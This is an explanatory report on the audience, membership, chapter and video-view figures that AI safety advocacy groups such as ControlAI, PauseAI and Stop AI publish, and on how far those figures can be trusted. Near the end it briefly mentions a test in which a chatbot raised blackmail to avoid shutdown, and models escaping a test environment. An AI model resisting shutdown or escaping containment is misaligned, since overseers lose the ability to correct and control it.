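# Audience, membership and volunteer figures of AI safety advocacy groups

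## The groups and what their numbers are meant to measure

AI safety advocacy groups are organisations that campaign to slow, pause or ban the development of the most powerful AI systems, chiefly because they believe such systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. They publish figures about themselves, such as the number of email subscribers, followers, local chapters, messages to lawmakers and people at a protest. Almost all of these figures are self-reported, meaning that the group published them and no independent party has checked them against the underlying records. The figures also count different things, and a number that is central to one group's plan may hardly matter to another's.

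### The groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group wants a worldwide halt to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. The international body is now called PauseAI Global and coordinates chapters, which are national or local groups using its name. National groups typically have their own website, social media accounts and legal entity, according to PauseAI's description of its structure.

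PauseAI lists PauseAI US among its national chapters, with Holly Elmore as executive director, but PauseAI Global's leaders call it a distinct entity with different leadership and a different approach. A figure given only for "PauseAI" may therefore cover either organisation or both.

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants an international prohibition on superintelligence, which it defines as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Its staff, fewer than 15 people in 2025, meet lawmakers to explain the extinction risk. By March 2026 they had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to ControlAI (2026). On the group's website, members of the public can join a mailing list and use tools to write to their own representatives.

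Stop AI (also written StopAI) works in the San Francisco area and seeks a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI generally more intelligent than any one human across all domains. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI and bonded over civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). Members have blocked and chained the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The group began very small. In December 2025, KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported that it consisted mostly of people who had once lived together in a house in West Oakland.

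Newer groups include Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026 to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US presidential election; Pull the Plug, whose British launch Morgan reported in February 2026; and Stop the AI Race, a campaign of protests against AI companies.

### The funnel, stage by stage

Sales departments picture the path from seeing an advertisement to buying a product as a funnel, with fewer people left at each step. For a campaign, the funnel runs from seeing a message to sustained volunteering. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, a 2026 appeal to donors by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, says that ControlAI approximates sales funnels and picks intermediate goals whose progress it can measure "as hard numbers".

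**Exposure** is usually counted in impressions, each of which is one display of an advertisement or post on a screen. Groups often report it as reach, which can mean either the number of people a message is said to have reached or the number of exposures, regardless of what those people did next. An impression count can show that a group bought or earned space on screens, but not how many people were looking, because one person can account for many impressions. Miotti and colleagues calculate that some 800 million impressions would let every American adult see ControlAI's advertisements about three times. A narrower campaign of similar size could reach a tenth of adults thirty times each.

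**Following.** A channel subscriber is an account that follows a video channel, much like a follower on other platforms. Following takes a deliberate click, so the figure is evidence of interest at that moment. But the account may since have become inactive, and its owner may be a journalist or a critic, or may not have watched any given video. Adding up followers across platforms counts many people more than once.

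**Joining a list.** A list subscriber is someone whose email address is on a group's mailing list. Subscribing is the first stage at which the group can contact people directly instead of depending on a platform to show them its posts. The number of addresses does not measure how many people open the emails, or how many signed up to do one thing and never came back.

The action that matters most in this field is constituent contact, which is a message, call or visit to an elected representative from someone who lives in the area represented. A count of these contacts shows that people did something a politician's office could notice, but not whether the office noticed. Messages also outnumber people when a supporter writes to several representatives or writes more than once.

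An active volunteer is a person who gives time repeatedly over a stated period, but the term means little unless the group also states how much time is required. ControlAI counts supporters who are willing to give five minutes a week. Maxime Fournes, now chief executive of PauseAI Global, spent two years as a full-time unpaid volunteer. Both fit the definition, so a total that combined them would be almost meaningless.

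**Leading others.** The smallest category is people who recruit volunteers and take responsibility for a team. The number of leaders gives some idea of how much a group could do without hiring more staff. The number of chapters is a weaker substitute, since a chapter may have fifty people who meet every week or only one person.

ControlAI is unusual in publishing a figure for nearly every stage. Miotti and colleagues report about 200 million impressions, 180,000 list subscribers, 30,000 people who have contacted a lawmaker, some 2,000 who have agreed to the five minutes a week, and dozens who came to pilot events in person. According to the same appeal, around 2 per cent of people act when ControlAI emails to ask them to contact lawmakers, or about 3,600 people if the email goes to the whole list. The 30,000 people who have contacted a lawmaker equal one in six of the list's subscribers,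 but that ratio does not measure how many people respond to an email.

The two rates are compatible because the 30,000 includes everyone who has ever acted, some of whom may have found the tool through an advertisement and never joined the list. The 2 per cent is the response to a single request, so it is the better guide to how many people would write next month.

### Vanity metrics and conversion measures

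A vanity metric is a figure that can grow without any change in what the group can get done. A conversion measure is the number or rate of people who moved from one stage of involvement to a more demanding one, such as from subscribing to writing to a lawmaker. The two can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a group launches a campaign in March and doubles its advertising in April.

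| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions in the month | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| People who wrote to a lawmaker in the month (one message each) | 400 | 400 |
| Writers per million impressions | 400 | 200 |
| Messages since launch | 400 | 800 |

At the end of April the group could truthfully announce that it had doubled both its monthly audience and its total number of messages. Its capacity has not changed, because 400 people still write when it asks, and there are now twice as many impressions for each person who writes. The running total is the more misleading of the two figures because it sounds like a measure of action, but a total since launch can never fall, even if the group is losing supporters.

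A count of 400 writers in both March and April doesn't show whether they were the same people. The group may have kept all its writers and found no new ones, or it may have lost everyone who wrote in March and gained 400 new writers in April. Only a record that follows individuals over time can distinguish these cases.

A group that stops approaching strangers and emails only its keenest supporters will raise its conversion rate even as fewer people act, so the rate should appear alongside the number of people who acted.

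### Two accounts of why numbers matter

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004) that movements press their claims through public displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They show worthiness through sober conduct and respectable participants, and unity through shared banners and a common demand. They show numbers through headcounts, petitions and messages from constituents, and commitment through a willingness to accept hardship or risk, from standing in the rain to facing arrest. Most of the figures that AI safety groups publish relate only to the third of these, numbers.

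Stop AI's protests have a different profile. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that more than 100 people demonstrated outside the AI company's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day it went public, and that police arrested four for blocking the doors. The crowd was modest but showed a good deal of commitment. Commitment of this kind can make a movement seem less worthy, at least to officials. After a jury convicted Stop AI member Wynd Kaufmyn in June 2026 over the chaining of OpenAI's doors, San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the notion that protesters may endanger public safety to make a point.

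PauseAI Global's leaders cite Tilly in their own defence. They answer the objection that many clumsy letters persuade nobody by saying that representatives give more weight to the number of letters and the effort behind them than to the prose. They add that skilled briefers can make the argument. They also favour tools that let a supporter register concern in a minute. This conflicts slightly with their emphasis on effort, because a message that takes less effort is weaker evidence about the person who sent it.

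In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared more and less active local chapters of two American associations, and distinguished mobilising from organising. Mobilising means getting as many people as possible to do one thing, usually by making it easy. Organising means training people, giving them responsibility and tying them to one another so that they can lead. The most active chapters did both. A group can reasonably judge its mobilising by messages sent or seats filled, but its organising is better judged by how many of last year's newcomers now run something.

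Doug McAdam (1986) studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. Nearly all of them believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having more ties to other participants and more experience of activism. A mailing list gives some indication that subscribers agree with a group, but very little information about their ties to other supporters.

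### What each group needs to count

Stop AI states its target as a share of the population. Its proposal cites research by Erica Chenoweth, in which campaigns that brought 3.5 per cent of a country's people into active peaceful protest very often succeeded in overthrowing a tyrannical government. In the United States that would be roughly 12 million people. It is far from clear that this finding applies to winning a ban on a technology from an elected government. The proposal also argues that a small group repeatedly barricading company entrances could stop AGI, and says that Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, won its first demand with far less than 1 per cent of the population. Stop AI should therefore count people in the street if the population threshold is what matters, or people willing to face arrest if barricades are enough, in which case the size of the crowd is secondary. Online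 followers matter to either plan only as possible recruits.

PauseAI Global says it is building a constituency politicians can "see and count". Its leaders reason that a lawmaker can accept the case for a pause and still do nothing, because acting would have drawbacks and no voter has asked for it. They say the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont told them at their Brussels conference in February 2026 that she agreed with them but wanted more public support. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* therefore puts growth first among the group's activities and gives recruitment as one reason for protests.

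On this reasoning, the useful figure is the number of people in a particular representative's district who repeatedly raise the subject. A worldwide total is a poor guide to that, since a thousand supporters scattered over fifteen countries may give no single politician a reason to act. PauseAI's procedure for new volunteers would yield other good measures. Someone who signs up is invited to a one-to-one call, and the caller asks them to act in a local group, start one or join a team. The share of sign-ups who reach each step is a conversion measure in the strict sense.

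Humans in Control has the plan closest to Han's idea of organising. Its paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams, an arrangement it calls a "snowflake". In August 2026 or shortly after, it said the plan's success would depend on whether volunteers stay and take on real responsibility, and whether their teams last without close direction from staff. It said it was too early to know.

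ControlAI relies mainly on direct briefings. Its strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is to design policies against superintelligence, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a stance. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats ControlAI's tools for citizens as a grassroots channel alongside the briefings.

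Such a plan is best tested by figures about lawmakers. ControlAI reports that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, though those who accept a meeting may be more receptive than those who decline. It also counts the public declarations about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence that lawmakers make after a briefing, and had 21 in the UK when Miotti and colleagues wrote. In Canada, a single employee with no policy background briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, which suggests that a group doesn't need a mass following to get meetings.

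ControlAI pursues a mass audience because, as Miotti and colleagues argue, governments rarely take bold positions unprompted. Officials get their sense of what is urgent from colleagues, family, the news, legislators and polls. A ban on superintelligence would mean giving up economic and military advantages, so pressure for it would have to come from many directions at once. Officials could easily ignore a demand from one small faction. In their view, the public also has to be aware of the risk of extinction specifically, because vague unease about AI would produce half-measures.

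If that is right, somebody who sees an advertisement and brings the subject up over dinner has helped, even if they join nothing, and no conversion measure counts them. Reach would then be a legitimate goal. PauseAI Global's leaders see subscriptions and signatures as the visible top layer of a movement and their own work as the organised commitment beneath it, but they regard the two approaches as complementary.

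Impressions are only an indirect measure of awareness. A more direct test would be to survey people before and after a campaign about whether they had heard that superintelligence might cause human extinction. Miotti and colleagues instead use a marketing rule of thumb that people need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it, and they cite some academic support for this. They also expect repetition to remain useful after people have seen a message dozens of times, but acknowledge that academic research does not support this.

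## Mailing lists, members and chapters as the groups report them

Few groups publish how many people are on their mailing lists and chat servers or how many chapters they have, though they can count these from their own records without an advertising platform or a polling firm. Many of the published figures are undated, some are running totals that cannot fall, and different groups use the same word for different things.

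### ControlAI's mailing list

ControlAI's mailing list appears to be the largest in the field. It held more than 200,000 addresses in May 2026, about a quarter in the UK and the rest in the United States, according to forum user lgonza, who co-wrote an assessment of ControlAI's parliamentary outreach on the Effective Altruism Forum. The figure is still self-reported, as the two co-authors drew on ControlAI's impact report, its website and communication with its staff. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and was co-founded by some of its staff. They disclose this as a potential conflict of interest and gave ControlAI the chance to comment on their draft.

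The UK quarter of ControlAI's list is 50,000 people, or about one UK resident in 1,400. The other 150,000 equal about one American in 2,300, so the list reaches a smaller share of people in the US, where most of the leading AI companies are based. If subscribers were spread evenly, each of the 650 members of the House of Commons would have about 77 in their constituency, and each of the 435 members of the US House of Representatives would have about 345 in their district. An even spread is unlikely, and a group that wants lawmakers to hear from their own voters needs to know which areas have few subscribers. ControlAI could probably work this out for anyone who has used its writing tools, since they have to ask where a person lives to find that person's representative.

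The split between countries is rough and leaves nobody for Canada or Germany, although ControlAI had an employee briefing lawmakers in each. Perhaps few Canadians and Germans had signed up, or perhaps the co-authors left them out when rounding.

Miotti and colleagues put the list at 180,000 in their appeal to donors, also from 2026. They probably wrote it before May, because they counted 89 Canadian lawmakers briefed, fewer than the 100 lgonza counted. If so, the list grew by about a ninth in at most four months. This net figure does not show how many people unsubscribed.

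ControlAI does not give the list much prominence. In its main results for December 2024 to January 2026, the figures for the public were the number of people who had written to a lawmaker and the number of messages they had sent. Those are a better measure of the group's strength than the number of addresses. By lgonza's figures, UK subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails, so even if nobody wrote twice, roughly four in five subscribers had never sent one.

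### PauseAI Global

PauseAI Global coordinates mostly on Discord, a chat platform. Its roadmap, a web page of plans and funding scenarios, lists more than 2,000 members on its Discord server and more than 100 volunteers among the group's achievements.

The roadmap is undated, but it was written when PauseAI had about €90,000 in the bank and was hoping to hire an organising director. A newer version of PauseAI's organisation page lists Irina Tavera in that job, so both counts are probably older than her appointment. They are also milestones, which PauseAI moves to its list of achievements once it reaches them. The server may since have grown far beyond 2,000 accounts, or the number of volunteers may have dropped below 100, without anyone having to edit the page.

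In mid-2026 PauseAI Global's leaders told potential donors that the group was active in over 15 countries and had thousands of supporters and volunteers in total. The combined figure doesn't show how many of these people volunteer.

On 25 March 2026, Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses a language model to compare claims with their sources, found 16 national chapters named on PauseAI's website. Eleven were in Europe: Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Spain, Sweden and the UK. The others were in Australia, Canada, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. None were in Asia or Latin America, a serious gap for a group that wants a worldwide treaty, since it would have to bind China.

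The 16 chapters include PauseAI US, which is a separate organization. Without it there were 15, one too few for "more than 15 countries". The leaders may have counted the United States, a country where PauseAI has volunteers but no chapter, or a chapter that opened after March.

They also reported that 12 national groups had taken part in PauseAI's first coordinated campaign during the previous six months. This is the most informative of the chapter figures because it counts only groups that did something. If all 12 were on the March list, about three-quarters of the chapters were active enough to take part.

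### PauseAI US

PauseAI US says on its page at Every.org, a fundraising site, that it has "founded over 50 local groups across 25 states". It recruits and trains a leader for each city, who runs events, collects petitions and arranges meetings between constituents and lawmakers.

PauseAI US's figure of "over 50" counts the groups it has founded, including any that have since dissolved, so it can only rise. The number still meeting could be 50 or far fewer. The page gave the same figure in May and October 2026, which would be accurate whether PauseAI US founded few or no groups over the summer or founded some and left the text unchanged.

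The only possible earlier count is a claim on Longterm Wiki that PauseAI US had six local groups. The wiki's own check in March 2026 found no confirmation of this on PauseAI's website, which listed only national chapters. Because the figure has no date or source, it is not enough to establish that the number of groups grew from six to more than 50.

Even if all 50 PauseAI US groups are active, half of the states have none, so half of US senators have no group among their constituents. Each group would have to span eight or nine districts to cover the whole House of Representatives. The group leaders are volunteers. PauseAI US advertised the role as part-time, at 5 to 10 hours a week, and asked for some knowledge of AI governance.

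### Newer groups

In an application on Manifund, a website where projects seek grants, Humans in Control proposed to open four campus chapters in the coming school year, beginning at the University of Virginia. It also published the measures by which it would judge them. Each chapter would typically start with about $2,000 for events and expenses, and unpaid students would lead it, supervised by paid staff.

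The number of chapters Humans in Control plans depends on the size of its grant. It would aim for four or more with $25,000 and up to about ten with $75,000, so a rise from four to ten would mainly show that a donor had given more money. The group seems aware of this, since it would also count active volunteers, trained leaders and the representatives its students had contacted and persuaded. It would consider moving the money elsewhere if a pilot produced few trained leaders, few returning volunteers or little action. It set no number for "few" and did not define an active volunteer, so the group itself would decide afterwards whether a pilot had failed.

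Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns for citizens' assemblies on AI, raises part of its money through memberships. These members presumably pay, so they would be easier to verify than any other kind, since an auditor could check the membership roll against bank statements.

Membership would have a further meaning in Firebell, a group proposed in *Memo* (Grace, 2026). People would become members by endorsing a statement that AI poses a dire threat to humanity and that this is an emergency. Their main task would be to spread the message and recruit more members, possibly with a leaderboard showing who had recruited whom. Membership growth would then be the group's purpose as well as its measure. A record of recruitment would also be useful for distinguishing members who had acted from those who had only endorsed the statement.

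### Stop AI

Stop AI seems to have published no count of its members, subscribers or chapters. Information about its size comes from reporters, who have described particular people and events but have not tried to estimate a total.

KQED's December 2025 account of a group made up mostly of former housemates suggests that it had dozens of people at most. Four months later, Sharon Goldman of *Fortune* interviewed Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's five co-leaders. The number of leaders doesn't establish the group's size, since a group of ten or of several hundred could have five. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, also reported that the group runs a public online forum, focuses on protests at AI companies' offices in San Francisco, and removed both of its founders in 2025.

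Protest attendance does not show how many members a group has. More than 100 people demonstrated at Anthropic's headquarters in November 2026, but a crowd can include passers-by, friends and members of other organisations. Stop AI, for example, had joined a protest in March under the banner of Stop the AI Race, so a headcount there would have included Stop AI's members in another campaign's turnout.

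A group that blockades doors has some reason not to publish its members' names, since police and company lawyers could read them. It could still publish a total, but its plan depends on people willing to face arrest, and a small total might discourage recruits or reassure the companies.

### The figures side by side

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), published on 25 November 2026, collects summaries of the field's grassroots organisations and is the nearest thing to a shared directory. Vael Gates, the founder of Humans in Control, had by then left full-time grassroots work and compiled the summaries with an anonymous co-author. The organisations wrote most of the summaries themselves, and Gates warns that nobody has independently verified the claims. A number that appears both in the roundup and on a group's website is therefore still only one piece of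 evidence.

Gates also uses the roundup to appeal for funding, arguing that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded area of AI safety given its urgency and potential, and that more money would be useful within weeks. Groups that write their own entries for such a document have good reason to choose their most impressive figures. The same incentive applies to most of the figures below, several of which come from pages written for donors.

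| Group | Figure | Date | What is counted | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 180,000 | 2026, probably before May | List subscribers | Miotti and colleagues |
| ControlAI | More than 200,000, about 25% in the UK | May 2026 | List subscribers | lgonza, partly from ControlAI staff |
| PauseAI Global | More than 2,000 | Undated | Accounts on its Discord server | PauseAI |
| PauseAI Global | More than 100 | Undated | Volunteers, with no threshold given | PauseAI |
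| PauseAI Global | 16 | March 2026 | National chapters on its website, including PauseAI US | Longterm Wiki, from PauseAI's own list |
| PauseAI Global | More than 15 | Mid-2026 | Countries with an organised presence | PauseAI Global's leaders |
| PauseAI Global | 12 | Mid-2026 | National groups in one coordinated campaign | PauseAI Global's leaders |
| PauseAI US | More than 50, in 25 states | Same figure in May and October 2026 | Local groups founded | PauseAI US |
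| Humans in Control | 4 | Planned for the 2026–27 school year | Campus chapters | Humans in Control |
| Stop AI | 5 | April 2026 | Co-leaders; no membership total known | Goldman |

Among these groups, growth can be estimated only for ControlAI's mailing list, and that estimate depends on a guess about which document came first. PauseAI Global reported 16 chapters in March and "more than 15" countries a few months later, but a count of chapters can't be compared with a count of countries, so these figures don't show whether the federation was expanding.

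The table also can't be used to rank the groups by size. ControlAI's 200,000 email addresses are a hundred times PauseAI's 2,000 Discord accounts, but joining a chat server takes more involvement than leaving an email address. A meaningful comparison would use the two groups' mailing lists, or their active volunteers under one definition. PauseAI has set up a newsletter, but the roadmap doesn't give its number of subscribers.

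### Who counts as a member

On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. The suspect had an account on PauseAI's Discord server. According to PauseAI, he had joined two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that the server was public and global, that PauseAI US organised in separate channels, and that the suspect had gone no further in onboarding and held no official role.

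Yet PauseAI counts "members in our Discord server" in its roadmap, and in that sense he was one. Neither statement is necessarily dishonest. On Discord, a member is any account that has joined a server and has not left or been removed. In Elmore's answer, a newcomer belongs to the group only after someone at PauseAI has met them and given them something to do. If a group reports the larger number to donors but relies on the narrower definition when a member is accused of a crime, readers need to know which definition a figure follows.

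Counting only the accounts that post would not have settled the matter, because thirty-four messages in two years, or about three every two months, may well be more than the typical account on a large server writes. Elmore drew the line at onboarding, which is more useful, and PauseAI can already count that way. It onboards new volunteers with one-to-one calls and manages its volunteers and teams in an Airtable database. It could publish separate counts, for the same day, of accounts on the server, people who have had the call, and people who now belong to a team.

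The suspect had also joined Stop AI's public forum. Stop AI says he introduced himself, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told yes, and stopped posting. He had accounts with two groups, and both say he was never a member. Adding up the groups' online communities to estimate the size of the movement would have counted him twice.

Ordinary supporters can also be counted more than once within PauseAI. PauseAI's global body runs the newsletter, the Discord server and the volunteer sign-up system, while national groups are encouraged to set up their own chats and social media accounts. When someone proposes a new chapter, PauseAI contacts all members and volunteers who have already signed up from that country. A supporter in Warsaw could therefore appear on the global newsletter, the global server, the list of volunteers and a Polish WhatsApp group. If PauseAI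 Poland and PauseAI Global each reported their supporters, both could correctly include her, so adding the two figures would count her twice. The federation could remove such duplicates by matching email addresses where people had used the same one, but Discord usernames and phone numbers in group chats are harder to match.

Dormant accounts also inflate a register. Mailing software usually drops an address once messages to it bounce, but an abandoned inbox can go on accepting mail for years. Open rates are a poor check because, since 2021, Apple's mail program has been able to load the hidden images that senders use to detect opening, even if nobody reads the message. Clicks and replies are better evidence. ControlAI's figure of 200,000 would be much more informative if the group also reported how many subscribers had clicked a link in the past three months. An invitation to a Discord server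 normally shows the number of accounts online beside the total, which allows a similar check, but PauseAI's roadmap gives only the total.

### What counts as a chapter

A chapter can have a name, a location and a website before it has recruited anyone. An older set of PauseAI instructions for starting a national group lists seven steps, and one founder could complete the first five alone. The founder announces the project on Discord, contacts the global body and receives an email address with the country's name in it, then creates a logo, a flyer and perhaps a website, and sets up a group chat and social media accounts. Recruiting people is the sixth step and organising activities is the seventh.

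PauseAI's guide similarly tells local organisers to work out a plan first. Once the plan is clear, PauseAI advises, "it's time to find volunteers for your local group". Some of the newest chapters on any list are therefore likely to be one person each.

The director of PauseAI UK, looking back on his first year of spending most of his time on the group, recalled that he had at first largely run the chapter by himself. By the end of that year, it had a deputy director and several volunteers with substantial responsibilities, some of whom were starting local groups of their own. It had also held two conferences and gathered the signatures of 63 UK politicians on an open letter. A count of national chapters would not show these changes, because PauseAI UK counted as one chapter at both the start and the end of the year.

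It is also unclear whether the British local groups count as chapters. PauseAI's older pages distinguish national groups from the local communities they manage. Under the newer definition, a chapter can be national, regional or based in a single city, although PauseAI notes that most are still national. If PauseAI began to list city groups alongside countries, its total could double without any new volunteers. PauseAI US already counts city groups and has more than 50, while PauseAI Global's list has one entry for the whole United States.

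PauseAI Global pays the directors of the chapters it considers strategically most important, while other chapters have leads who are volunteers or are employed by the chapter itself. All of these directors and leads attend monthly coordination meetings. PauseAI could check its chapter directory against attendance at these meetings, counting a chapter only if someone from it had attended one in the past three months. This would still include one-person chapters, but it would remove those whose founder had moved on.

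## Social followings, video views and paid advertising

A group can count its own mailing list, but its follower and view counts come from YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X. Those companies decide what to count, and YouTube has changed its definition of a view twice since the start of 2025.

### What counts as a view

Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame of a video in any format, according to YouTube (2026). If a video starts playing because a viewer's cursor rests on its thumbnail, YouTube adds a view. If the viewer scrolls past the thumbnail without touching it, YouTube records only a thumbnail impression. Its older measure, now called "engaged views", requires a click or a few seconds of watching. Most of YouTube's analytics still use engaged views, as do its rules on which channels can earn money.

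YouTube had already changed the definition of a view for Shorts, its vertical videos of up to three minutes. Since 31 March 2025, every start or replay has counted as a view, with no minimum watch time, according to a YouTube help page. A clip that plays five times on a loop therefore gains five views. TikTok and Instagram Reels already counted a view from the moment a video starts, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube Shorts changes view count rules to match TikTok, Instagram*. Since April 2026, views of still images in the Shorts feed have also counted towards the total on a channel's page.

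The view count under a post on X measures impressions, so it rises even if nobody reads the post. X counts video plays separately and has traditionally required two seconds of playback with at least half the picture visible.

YouTube applied the August 2026 rule only to new views, so the total for a video from June 2026 now mixes two definitions. If a group's monthly views jumped that September, part of the increase may have come from thumbnails that started playing automatically. Only the group could check this, using its private YouTube dashboard, where engaged views are still available.

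Suppose a platform shows a video's thumbnail 1,000 times to 400 people, and 100 of them each start the video once and watch for three minutes on average. The video has 1,000 impressions, a unique reach of 400, 100 views and five hours of watch time. A group could truthfully publish any of these as the size of its audience. Unique reach comes closest to a count of people, but platforms estimate it from accounts and devices, and someone who uses both TikTok and YouTube will appear in both companies' figures.

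### Followings of the three groups

PauseAI aims to grow its social media presence. Its roadmap gives the number of accounts on its Discord server but no social media follower counts. ControlAI's summary of its results for December 2024 to January 2026 gives the followings of the creators it worked with but not its own. Neither document can be used to compare the group's following with Stop AI's on a given date.

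Profile pages show current follower counts but not past ones, so measuring growth requires an earlier record. PauseAI would also need to decide whether to include its national chapters' followers, many of whom presumably follow the global body too. Saying reliably which of the three groups has the largest following would require counts taken from all their profiles on the same day.

A low follower count might not matter much to ControlAI, because it gets most of its video audience through other people's channels. All the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026). One paid collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million views.

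### Creator partnerships

ControlAI reports 14 videos made with content creators whose channels have more than 20 million subscribers in total. The subscriber total does not measure how many people watched the videos.

View counts are known for a few of ControlAI's partnerships. Besides the collaboration that drew 1.6 million views, ControlAI sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, Hank Green's popular science channel, which drew 1.8 million. A much smaller channel, Siliconversations, made a video urging viewers to email their representatives. It had drawn about 80,000 views and prompted some 2,000 emails, according to a comment by the video-maker Michaël Trazzi on Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025). Together, the three videos had about 3.5 million views. If all three are among the 14, the other 11 would need to average 1.5 million views each for total views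 to match the 20 million subscribers.

On 4 October 2026, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, by Team Human, a campaign for an international slowdown of AI, advertised the support of creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers. It listed the creators by subscriber count, and the first 21 add up to about 276 million. Mark Rober, who makes science and engineering videos, has 83.1 million, and the animation channel Kurzgesagt has 25.6 million. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported the campaign's launch in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #83*. The Center, a US non-profit, will deliver the campaign's signatures to lawmakers.

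The number of distinct accounts behind the 300 million could be anywhere from 83.1 million, if everyone who subscribed to the smaller channels also subscribed to Rober's, to the full 300 million, if no account subscribed to more than one of the channels. Only YouTube has the data to narrow that range, but some overlap is likely. For example, Rebecca Zamolo, with 23.3 million subscribers, and Matt Slays, with 8.92 million, are married and appear in each other's videos. Several of the channels also make videos for children, who can't vote, and most have viewers all over the world, so the total is a particularly weak guide to how many constituents a given lawmaker would hear from.

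Signing the statement does not oblige the creators to make a video about it. Their reasons for signing also varied. Joseph's Machines cited an incident in which AI models escaped a test environment, while Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation and Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment. If they explained their reasons to their subscribers, each audience would hear a rather different message.

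Even a strong recommendation from a famous creator may bring in few viewers. In late 2025, Green urged his followers to watch, and then rewatch, a video from AI in Context, a channel run by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The video was about MechaHitler, an incident in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. The channel's team noticed no effect on views, although many commenters said they had subscribed because of Green.

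Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel *Species*, told an audience in Berkeley that one of his videos flopped at first. It covered a test by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot raised blackmail as a way to prevent its own shutdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the video reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. Apparently nothing else about the video had changed, so its view count partly reflected how well the title worked.

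Sponsors can't assume that a partner shares their view either. Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", while taking the opposing arguments seriously. Some videos that AI safety groups support don't discuss extinction. If ControlAI wants the public to know about that risk in particular, a view of a general video about strange AI behaviour contributes less than a view of one that explains the risk.

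Donors and non-profits now pay for many of the videos about AI safety, so a rise in the number of videos partly reflects their spending. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 projects by April 2026 through an accelerator launched in 2025, and it wrote on the application form that it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of their content dealt with AI's effects on society.

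### What a dollar buys in viewing time

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to put AI safety video channels on a common scale, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities. They were not disinterested. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, the version for Manifund's newsletter, note that Manifund has funded such videos and may do more of it. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

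quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They divide the result by the net cost of the videos, which includes a market wage for unpaid work and subtracts sponsorship and advertising income. Abramovitch used watch data where creators sent it. Otherwise he took views and video lengths from YouTube and assumed that the average viewer watched 33 per cent of a video.

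Qa is the weight for the audience. It is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and rises with influence, wealth or the chance of a useful career. Qf is the weight for fidelity, meaning how well the video conveys its message and how important that message is. It is measured against an average video by Robert Miles, a YouTuber who has explained AI safety for about a decade. A video has a Qf of 0.5 if someone would trade two minutes of it for one minute of a Miles video.

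Qm, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator most wants people to hear. Abramovitch gives the example of someone who mainly wants viewers to move into AI safety careers and assigns the message "pause AI" a weight of 0.5. PauseAI would presumably assign it 1, which would double the video's value for the same number of viewers.

By this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The best results came from creators who earned money from their work, such as Spartz and the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips did worse. For comparison, Abramovitch calculated that paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and that promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would buy about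 8 minutes, or 24 when adjusted for a mostly American audience.

Part of that gap comes from the weights, since every channel had an audience weight of at least 2, while the wage and YouTube promotion figures were unweighted. Mox, a San Francisco venue, later cited about 120 viewer minutes per dollar when pitching a creator fellowship. If that figure is unweighted, as the wording suggests, it is still 12 times the minutes a dollar would buy at the global average wage.

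The estimate for Miles's own channel depends heavily on the inputs. Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer minutes at a cost of $1 million, assuming ten years' work at $100,000 a year, which gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. Miles's audience weight was 12, his fidelity was 1 by definition, and his message weight was also 1. Multiplying 31.6 by these weights gives about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

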